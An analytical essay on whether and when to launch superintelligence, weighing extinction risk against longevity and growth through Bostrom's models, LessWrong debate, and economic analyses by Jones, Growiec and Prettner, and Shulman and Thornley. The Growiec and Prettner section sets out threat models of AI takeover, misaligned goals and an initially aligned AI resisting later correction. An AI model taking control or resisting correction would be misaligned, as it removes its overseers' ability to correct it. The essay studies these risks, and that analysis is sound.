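The remark that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence assumes that medicine will not prevent those deaths without it. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI at the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years now. His simple model puts the chance of such a breakthrough at zero. If there were a 10% chance that living people would get the full 1,400 years without superintelligence, the break-even probability would fall from 97% to 87%, and at a 50% chance it would fall to 49%. Slow progress in longevity research therefore supports his case, but the 97% figure holds only if that research is almost certain to fail.

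Narrower AI systems might provide some of the help. One commenter argued that people do not have to choose between building an autonomous, general superintelligence and giving up ambitious medicine. Bostrom allows that specialised systems could produce a breakthrough without full deployment, though he thinks this more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, pointed out that a similar calculation supports cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it fails, the person stays dead, but nobody else dies. Bostrom replied that today's methods have a reasonable chance of preserving people well enough, and may have had it for decades, but that hardly anyone signs up. This is some evidence against his premise about what people value, because if most people wanted another 1,400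 years as much as the model assumes, even a small chance of revival should attract many of them. They may think cryonics has no chance of working, or they may want very long lives less than the model assumes.

### What a count of life-years leaves out

Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that such a calculation leaves out things ordinary people want, including happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but that people also love their parents, who have less time left. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better, and noted that most people already use devices they don't understand. He conceded that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

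That concession is larger than it looks, because the third premise limits whose interests count but not what those interests can be. Even on a person-affecting view, a woman alive today who wants humanity to outlast her has an interest that extinction would defeat. Bostrom leaves out her wish because the fourth premise measures her interests in years of life. Including it would still leave open whether people who don't yet exist have interests of their own.

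Other commenters doubted that people want extreme longevity. One observed that societies give it no priority and tend to regard it as a neurotic wish of the super-rich. Another thought that many religious or conservative people would find biological immortality repellent. Someone who places no value on extra years would use the formula with equal lifespans, so launching is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1 − q0/q1. That limit is 50% if superintelligence makes life twice as good and zero if it makes life no better.

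### Priority to the worst off

So far each person's years have counted equally. Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose from the gamble and more to gain, and those who are old or ill may not live long enough to take it later at better odds.

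The interests of older and younger people conflict most when the medical gain is modest. Suppose a successful launch adds 20 years to everyone's life. For a person with 8 years left, launching now is better than never launching if the extinction probability is below 71%. For a person with 60 years left, the limit is 25%. Giving the older person more weight favours launching.

Bostrom argues that the world's poor have less reason to wait than the rich because, on average, they can expect to die sooner. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says this only narrows the gap in remaining years between rich and poor countries. His argument depends on the poor getting the treatment. If it reached them decades after it reached the rich, they would bear the same risk of extinction for a smaller benefit, and giving them priority could favour waiting.

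It is also unclear who counts as badly off when lifespans differ. Old people are worse off if we count the years they have left, but young people are worse off if we count the years they have already lived. Bostrom rejects counting only the years already lived. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it merely for having lived fewer years. He prefers to compare total lifespans. By this measure, people of about 80 are the worst off in rich countries, because children can expect to benefit from many more decades of medical progress. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the comparison, and he leaves the result open.

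On the "full cup" view, by contrast, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much beyond 70 adds little, like pouring more into a full cup. Most of the 1,400 years would then be nearly worthless, although better quality of life would still count. People over 70 would have little to lose from a launch or to gain from a longer life, while the young could lose decades they still need. Giving priority to the worst off would now mean protecting the young, and Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would be significantly later.

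He thinks the view confuses age with the things that usually come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing abilities. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. When researchers asked the survivors again a year later, they were even less willing to trade time for health. The study is good evidence that life can remain precious after 80, even in poor health. It is much weaker evidence about the value of a person's 500th year, and most of the life expectancy in the simple model comes from years like that.

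### A deal that kills 97% of people

Bostrom writes in a footnote to the paper that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. This led one LessWrong commenter to a more damaging example, a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Among 8 billion people, 240 million would survive, with 336 billion years of life between them. Without the deal, 8 billion people would have 40 years each, or 320 billion in total. Under the simple model, the deal scores higher than no deal, and the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies.

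Nearly everyone would find the deal monstrous, but the commenter argued that the gamble is worse if people care even slightly about humanity's future, because the deal's 240 million survivors could have descendants, while the gamble will probably leave nobody alive. Anyone who thinks the deal is unfair can suppose that a lottery picks the survivors, either individually or in whole groups of family and friends.

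Bostrom answered that he had not meant the model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that advanced AI would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and it ignores how the years are distributed among people and the diminishing value of extra years, which he includes in later models. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. Such a lottery also leads to very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians dislike even when everybody had the same chance.

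The first answer is correct, so nobody should quote the 97% figure as a level of risk worth taking. The commenter replied that the problem remains at lower percentages, since in one of the timing models, launch would occur with a 32% chance of extinction remaining. The distinction between killing and allowing death gives less protection than it might seem to, because launching a system that may kill everyone is itself an act by the developer. The equality of universal death hardly counts in its favour. The example does not refute the arithmetic of life expectancy, but it makes the fourth premise very hard to accept as a complete guide to action.

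### Consent and the limits of the paper

Häggström wants most of humanity to give informed consent before anyone builds advanced AI, as a patient does before surgery, and complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. He offers no survey to support this. He considers it paternalism to reply that people misjudge their own interests and would choose differently if they understood the offer, and an especially bad kind when the offer carries a 95% chance that everyone dies.

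Kulveit had raised a similar point, and Bostrom replied that analysing an operation does not take the decision away from the patient. Someone can work out how a choice would affect various interests without saying who should make it. He also expected the actual decision to come from processes that are far from ideal, so the practical question was how people might nudge them. Bostrom's distinction is clear, but his analogy helps his critics on the question of who decides. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds. Even a majority vote would fall short of that standard, because it would expose the minority to a risk they had rejected. A ban would overrule dying people who wanted to take the chance, but they can't take it alone, because a launch endangers everybody else.

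Häggström also objects to how Bostrom limits the paper to people now alive. He calls the passage setting this limit "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as the mere output of a calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postponing the one that includes future generations. The LessWrong commenter habryka similarly complained that Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" in the conclusion without repeating the moral assumptions behind it.

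In the LessWrong thread, Bostrom said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own considered position. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to study the parts one at a time, as he had done with the impersonal view in several earlier papers. This is a fair defence of the method, which philosophers often use, but a weaker defence of the wording. The version on his website says it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version says only that this "becomes plausible". "Plausible" fits the argument better, since the claim depends on unmeasured risks and untested medicine.

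### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, who opposes a pause in AI development, goes further than Bostrom. He thinks policy should usually serve the billions of people alive today, and that giving full weight to every possible future person makes the living count for almost nothing. He rejects that result whatever the risk from AI. He also denies that the survival of the human species should automatically take priority over other moral goals.

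He writes that if a pause set back major medical discoveries by even a decade, it could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people. That estimate is probably too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in a decade from all causes, and a delay that long can't cause more deaths than that unless death rates rise. The true number would depend on how many of those deaths AI could have prevented, but even a tenth would be 62 million.

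Barnett also doubts that a pause would achieve much. Developers might not use the extra time well, and could use it to entrench existing biases and social structures. He expects that enforcing a pause would take surveillance and coercion more burdensome than the controls on nuclear weapons. He concedes that a short pause of known length, spent on improving how AI is built and with no other drawbacks, might help somewhat.

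Much of the LessWrong debate that followed was about whether delaying a cure harms anybody. One commenter said that delay only withholds a benefit, arguing that a patient can sue the factory whose pollution caused the cancer, but nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. Barnett replied that regulation is different from retirement because it stops willing people by force, like a gunman who prevents a surgeon from operating. The commenter answered that the disease is still what kills the patient, and that calling regulation harmful unfairly puts a heavier burden of proof on its supporters.

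Barnett is right that a forced delay needs a justification, but his surgeon endangers only the patient. If the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital, stopping it by force could be right, depending on how large the danger was and how many patients were dying without the operation. Barnett accepts part of this, saying that his case for moving faster depends in large part on the risk being low.

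## How much extinction risk economic models tolerate

Barnett's case for moving faster depends on the risk from AI being low, and economists have tried to work out how low it would have to be. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that rapidly makes people richer but might also kill everyone. His answer depends heavily on how much people who are already rich would gain from more money.

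### A rule for when to stop

Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate g in every year the AI runs, and humanity faces a chance δ of extinction in each of those years. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c = c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all T years of growth and risk happen at once. The survivors then each consume c every year forever, and the only decision is how large to make T.

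Let u(c) be the value, or utility, of a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero. A society that wants the highest expected value should make e^(−δT) × u(c) as large as possible. One more year of AI brings a chance δ of losing everything, at an expected cost of δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c. If u′(c) is the value of one extra dollar, that gain is worth g × c × u′(c). Society should continue while the gain is larger than the cost, and stop when

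v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Jones estimates v from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. A 40-year-old American might live another 40 years, which makes each year worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

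For g he uses 10%, about five times the American growth rate of the past 150 years. He chose a generous figure on purpose, and in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects the tasks that AI can't yet do to delay such growth. For δ he tries 1% and 2%, both of which he says he made up. At 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. At 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should stop at once. The same is true for any yearly risk above g/6, or about 1.67%.

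### Why risk aversion matters so much

The time v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ, which describes how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The usual utility function is u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes ū + ln c when γ = 1. Jones sets average American consumption today at 1 and chooses the constant ū so that v starts at 6.

With γ = 1, v equals 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold, which is roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, during which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has grown 57%. Society then runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. With γ = 3, society stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2% chance.

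The table shows what happens at other levels of yearly risk. The rows for 1% and 2% are Jones's, and the others follow from his formula.

| Yearly extinction risk | Years of AI, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years of AI, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 1, a safer AI leads to a higher total risk, because society runs it for longer. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk that society accepts approaches 63%. With γ = 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and the yearly risk. The top row also requires extrapolating the logarithmic curve a long way. After 140 years of 10% growth, people would be 1.2 million times richer, and nobody has evidence about how much they would value another doubling.

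People with different incomes would disagree even if they shared the same γ. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would want the AI switched on at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who consumes over 57% more than the average would not want it switched on at a yearly risk of 1%. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones thinks poorer countries may likewise tolerate more risk because an extra thousand dollars means more to them. His argument, like Bostrom's about the poor, assumes that the benefits reach them.

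### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction when society adopts the AI. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year forever instead of 2%. He also considers a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. Without AI, people die at a rate of 1% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years, and they discount the future by another 1% a year. The highest acceptable risk, or cutoff, is one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it.

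When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. An average American today has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Infinite consumption would therefore add only a sixth to the value of a year of life, and ordinary 2% growth would provide part of that gain anyway. Discounted utility over the whole future totals 325 with 2% growth and 350 with infinite consumption from the first day, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. When γ = 3, people are even closer to the maximum, and the cutoff is 2.6%.

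| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Utility in this model is bounded, meaning it has a maximum, whenever γ is above 1, but how close people already are to that maximum matters more than whether it exists. At γ = 1.01 the maximum is 106. An American's current utility is 6, so nearly all the possible gain is still ahead, and a singularity is worth up to a 93% risk of extinction. At γ = 1 or below there is no maximum, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing. He told SIEPR that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity", which is nearly right if γ is 2 but badly wrong if it is 1.01.

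The other large change in the table comes from medicine. If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years, and the cutoff for γ = 2 under 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that lives saved and lives risked are "in the same units". A person who might die of cancer or of an AI catastrophe cares about the sum of the two risks, so a reduction in one offsets an increase in the other. Extra money, by contrast, adds less and less utility as people get richer.

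When γ is 2 or more, the case for accepting a large extinction risk rests mostly on better medicine rather than faster growth. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the formula would still give a cutoff of 26% for γ = 2. Most of that comes from discounting. Mortality and impatience together reduce the weight of each later year by 2%, and halving mortality cuts that to 1.5%, which on its own allows a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Without impatience, the limit would be 1 − 100/200, or 50%, as in Bostrom's rule. Jones thinks an AI that could raise growth to 10% would surely reduce mortality too. That is plausible, but nothing in the model supports a halving in particular.

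Jones acknowledges several omissions. In the model, society can't wait until AI is safer, although an extension of his work adds that option. Like Bostrom's simple model, it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Lower discount rates can also greatly raise or lower the cutoff, depending on whether AI lengthens lives.

### When the danger continues after launch

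In both of Jones's models, a society that survives its use of AI is safe from it afterwards. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, drop that assumption. They argue that growth could explode only after an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. In their calculations, the economy grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover and at 5% to 40% with one. People therefore have to give up control permanently to get the faster growth.

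Growiec and Prettner break the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an initially aligned AI resists later correction (p₄). The total probability is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Setting all four at 50%, to represent complete ignorance, gives 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations.

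The fourth probability covers AI that goes wrong slowly. It might pursue a measure of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water, and do no harm until it finds a way to produce everything else without fresh water. The AI might also stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up, such as pollution, new weapons and the psychological harm of living without any real control. People who noticed such a danger would probably spend more on safety as they got richer, but an AI with fixed goals might not.

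One of their models represents this by letting the yearly extinction hazard rise with consumption towards a ceiling. At 10% growth and a 1% discount rate, people would do better without the AI if the ceiling were above about 0.44% a year when γ (which they write θ) is 1, or about 0.002% when it is 1.5. Over a century, those hazards amount to a 36% and a 0.2% chance of extinction. If the hazard instead rises with the logarithm of consumption without a ceiling, and γ is 1.5 or more, the AI is worth having only if consumption has an extremely weak effect on the hazard.

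They also calculate the highest one-time extinction risk they would accept at the moment of takeover. In their preferred case, with γ = 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the limit is 0.28%. They would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The two results are nearly equivalent because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 carries about 0.28% of the total weight.

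### Why the two sets of limits differ

Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and 30% growth is far below Jones's cutoff for 10% growth, which is 4.9% even at γ = 2, mainly because they value life much more highly. Jones fixes a year of life at six years of consumption for every γ. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and derive the value of life from the formula. Their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which for an average American would put subsistence at around a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption at γ = 1 and about 430 at γ = 1.5. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left, the value at γ = 1.5 is nearly $700 million per life, or about 70 times the figure that Jones uses.

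The table separates this effect from the effect of risk aversion. Its last row keeps their growth and discount rates but fixes the value of a year of life at six years of consumption. It also assumes a constant hazard, which is close to their model, where the hazard starts at about 90% of its ceiling.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner, in years of consumption | 11 | 430 |
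| Highest acceptable yearly hazard in their model | 0.44% | 0.002% |
| Highest acceptable yearly hazard if a year of life is worth six years of consumption | 0.59% | 0.10% |

Their limit falls about 250-fold between the two columns, but only about sixfold when the value of life is held constant. Risk aversion alone therefore lowers the limit much less than their results suggest. Holding the value of life constant also raises the limit in their preferred case from 0.28% to about 16%.

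They also leave out the possibility that AI lengthens lives, and they acknowledge that including it would favour taking the risk. If part of their 3% discount rate reflects the fear of death, and better medicine lowers the rate to 2.5%, the preferred limit rises from 0.28% to about 17%, even with a year of life worth 430 years of consumption. However, they take better account of irreversibility. Jones's society can switch the AI off after 4.5 years, while theirs faces the hazard for ever. If a takeover is permanent, a yearly risk of 1% is far worse than it looks in Jones's first table.

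Both pairs of assumptions share a simpler one, that a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work like Jones's takes this for granted. Bostrom, by contrast, allows that a misaligned superintelligence might spare some or all people.

Growiec and Prettner regard γ = 1.5 as realistic because most estimates are above 1. They caution, however, that economists usually estimate γ from how people spread their consumption over time, and it isn't obvious that the same number describes how humanity should feel about extinction. They also worry that the political leaders and chief executives who will make the choice may be far more willing to gamble than the average person. Jones raises the same concern about the entrepreneurs who build AI. A calculation with γ = 2 shows how much risk a cautious public should accept, but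 a founder whose own γ is 0.7 may disregard it.

### How much to spend on safety

People can also spend money to lower the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI whatever happens, and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. He counts only the lives of people alive today.

He starts with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans and had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In response, Americans cut back their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. If AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade, he argues, spending a similar share of GDP could be reasonable. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Another difference is that people who stayed at home were protecting themselves by a method they had good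 reason to trust, while no such precaution exists against a misaligned superintelligence.

His second starting point is the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, compared with average GDP per person of about $85,000 a year. If the danger lies within the next two decades, people could spread the cost over 20 years, at a little over 5% of GDP a year. This stretches the evidence, which comes from choices people make about risks closer to 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of that size can't necessarily pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk. The calculation also assumes that the money would remove the whole risk.

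Jones's formal model accounts for both problems. Spending more leaves people with less to consume, which makes each remaining dollar more valuable, and some of the risk may be impossible to remove however much is spent. He chooses the following values and runs 10 million simulations, drawing each value at random from its range.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
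| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

He holds γ at 2 and discounts the future by 1% a year. With the baseline values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life reduces the best share to 8.3%. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share would be 5.9%. Across all the simulations, the best share averages 8.1%, and it is at least 1% in 65% of them. The 65% figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability that such spending is worthwhile.

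In a third of the simulations, the best policy is to spend nothing. This happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones gives an approximate condition: spend nothing if

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.6 and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6. If the extinction risk were 0.1%, it would be 0.3. In either case society should spend nothing.

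### A problem with the ten years

Spending a full year's GDP looks like a bad purchase when checked directly against the baseline figures. It would cost $85,000 per person and remove half of the removable risk, or 0.25 percentage points, a reduction worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. Yet the model's optimal spending is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

The mismatch arises because Jones's March 2025 draft counts ten years of spending (T = 10) when calculating how far the risk falls, but weighs only one year of lost consumption against the value of the lives saved. If both sides cover ten years, the risk needed to justify any given level of spending is ten times higher. The other baseline values then imply spending nothing when the extinction risk is below about 2.4%, 8.3% of GDP a year when it is 5%, and 15.8% when it is 10%.

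Large spending could still be justified on this accounting. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If those estimates are roughly right, there is still a case for spending several percent of GDP. But a 1% risk is no longer enough on the baseline assumptions, and spending 1% of GDP would be justified in fewer than 65% of the simulations. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) quotes Jones as saying that even a 1% probability justifies actions that are "economically large and meaningful". That can still be true if some safety measures are much cheaper than the model assumes.

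Growiec and Prettner reach far higher figures. Even at γ = 1, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they find that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less drastic than it sounds, because consumption that grows at 30% a year increases eightfold in seven years. People would start at an eighth of today's living standard, return to it after seven years, and become much richer later. The figure measures how much a safe boom would be worth, not whether money could make the boom safe or whether anyone would accept those first seven years.

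### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments already use the value of a statistical life to judge road safety and pollution rules. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance that one of these three sources causes such a catastrophe at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

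They propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that watches waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, stronger nuclear agreements and research on AI safety. They expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the argument is arithmetic:

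1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so a reduction of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even on these cautious assumptions, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefit is more than 20 times the cost with the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic. These figures exclude lives saved in other countries.

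The reduction of 0.1 points is the weakest part of the calculation, because their defense of it can't be tested. They imagine a thousand worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and say that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package must lower the risk by at least about 0.06 points to be worthwhile, which leaves little room for error, though their preferred assumptions would leave much more.

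They are also far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce extinction risk. Their $400 billion is about 1.4% of a year's American GDP, and on Jones's baseline assumptions, spending that much would reduce the risk by only about 0.005 points, a twentieth of what they expect. Some of the gap probably comes from what the package would fund. Vaccines and pathogen monitoring are familiar technologies, and the budget behind the $400 billion includes at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. That is $1 billion a year, whereas 1% of American GDP would be about $280 billion. Their argument strongly supports buying the cheap measures first, but it gives little support for spending on AI at the scale Jones has in mind unless researchers can find ways to use that much money well.

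Even spending that passes this test may not happen. Shulman and Thornley note that a safer world would benefit many people, but hardly anyone has an interest in working for one, because those who do the work bear most of the cost and receive a tiny part of the benefit. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, add that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater danger can leave them less willing to pay to avoid it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a similar problem among investing firms, which under some conditions install more AI than is good for people because each ignores how its own investment adds to the common risk. Human welfare would then rise if they all cut back slightly, but no single firm has a reason to go first. Jones suggests that governments could tax the chips that AI runs on and spend the revenue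 on safety research.

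## How long to wait for safer AI

Spending on safety helps only if the research finishes before someone deploys the AI, so the date of deployment matters as well as the budget. Bostrom's comparison between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of launching later, once safety research has lowered the risk. But people keep dying in the meantime, so the best date is the one after which further delay would do more harm than good.

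### A rule for the launch date

Damon Binder worked out a simple rule in 2021, which Bostrom cites among the forerunners of his own. Suppose humanity faces a constant danger of extinction from other sources, such as nuclear war, and a successful superintelligence would end that danger. Let b be the chance per year of extinction from those sources, p the chance that a launch today would cause extinction, and r the yearly rate at which safety research reduces p. Waiting a year lowers the launch risk by about r × p. It also costs about b × (1 − p), the chance that another disaster comes first and prevents a launch that would have succeeded. The two are equal when

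p = b/(b + r).

If b is 0.1% a year and research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, humanity should wait until that risk is about 1%. If b is 1% a year, it should launch when the risk is about 9%. A government that expects a war to destroy it faces a higher b than humanity as a whole, so it would accept a riskier launch.

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to ordinary deaths. As before, m0 is a person's chance per year of dying without superintelligence and m1 the chance per year after a successful launch. Launching today gives a person (1 − p)/m1 expected years. Each year of waiting has three effects on that figure:

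- The person lives through the year, which adds 1.
- They may die before the launch, which subtracts m0 × (1 − p)/m1.
- The launch becomes safer, which adds r × p/m1.

The gains equal the loss when

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by 10% a year (r = −ln 0.9 = 0.105), people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%. That means waiting about 8 months if the risk starts at 20% and about 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

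When the risk is 50%, waiting another year lowers it by 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, and launching at once would have saved half of them, so the loss from waiting is only 1.25 points. When the risk is 10%, waiting a year lowers it by 1 point, and the loss is 2.25 points. This comparison depends only on the current risk, the death rates and the speed of progress. People who started at 50% and waited nine years face the same choice as people who started near 18.6%. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach a given level of risk.

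The table applies the formula at other speeds.

| Fall in risk per year | Launch once the risk is below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
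| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

From a starting risk of 50%, the optimal wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Very fast research removes most of the danger within a couple of years, while very slow research achieves so little that people may as well launch at once. Pessimism about safety research can be a reason to launch early, unless the risk is so high that never launching is better. This is an odd conclusion to act on, since someone who expects little from safety research may also doubt that a launch would bring 1,400 years of life.

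The waits in the table are probably too short, because they assume a constant death rate of 1 in 40, which is about three times the real one and so overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With the real rate of about 0.78% a year, the threshold for a risk that falls by 10% a year drops from 18.6% to about 6%. If the risk started at 20%, people would wait about a decade instead of 8 months, even accounting for the rise in their death rate as they age.

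Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Bostrom's basic model, a 14-year wait is best if the risk starts at about 80%. With real death rates, a starting risk of around a third would be enough to justify the same wait.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Discounting the future at a rate ρ changes the rule to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r). At 3% a year, the threshold falls from 18.6% to 15.1%, because discounting gives less weight to the distant centuries that a launch might add.

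Better quality of life has the opposite effect. If life after the launch is twice as good as now, the threshold at a 3% discount rate rises to 24.7%. Without discounting, doubling the quality would raise it only from 18.6% to 18.9%, because the extra centuries outweigh everything else. Discounting therefore delays the launch when people want a longer life and brings it forward when they want a better one. But even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately at a risk above 34%, since people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

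Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion by having value rise with the 0.74 power of a person's discounted, quality-adjusted years. The table uses his formulas and assumes that the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
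| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 24.7% | none | 6.7 years |
| The same, with caution | 18–21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Caution makes less difference than one might expect. Even if value rose only with the square root of a person's years, the wait from a starting risk of 50% would be about ten years. The last row gives a range because the starting risk matters slightly under this assumption. People who have waited longer have already lived more of their lives, so they have less to lose.

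The death rate before launch could also change. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to rise than fall around the time AGI becomes possible, because near-AGI systems could spread biological weapons or provoke a major war, while new medicines need long trials. If the death rate doubled to 1 in 20, the basic threshold would rise from 18.6% to 32%. If medicine instead cut it to 1 in 1,400 before any launch, the threshold in the third row would fall from 24.7% to 11%. Even then, people would have a reason to launch eventually, for the sake of a better life.

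### When the benefit is economic growth

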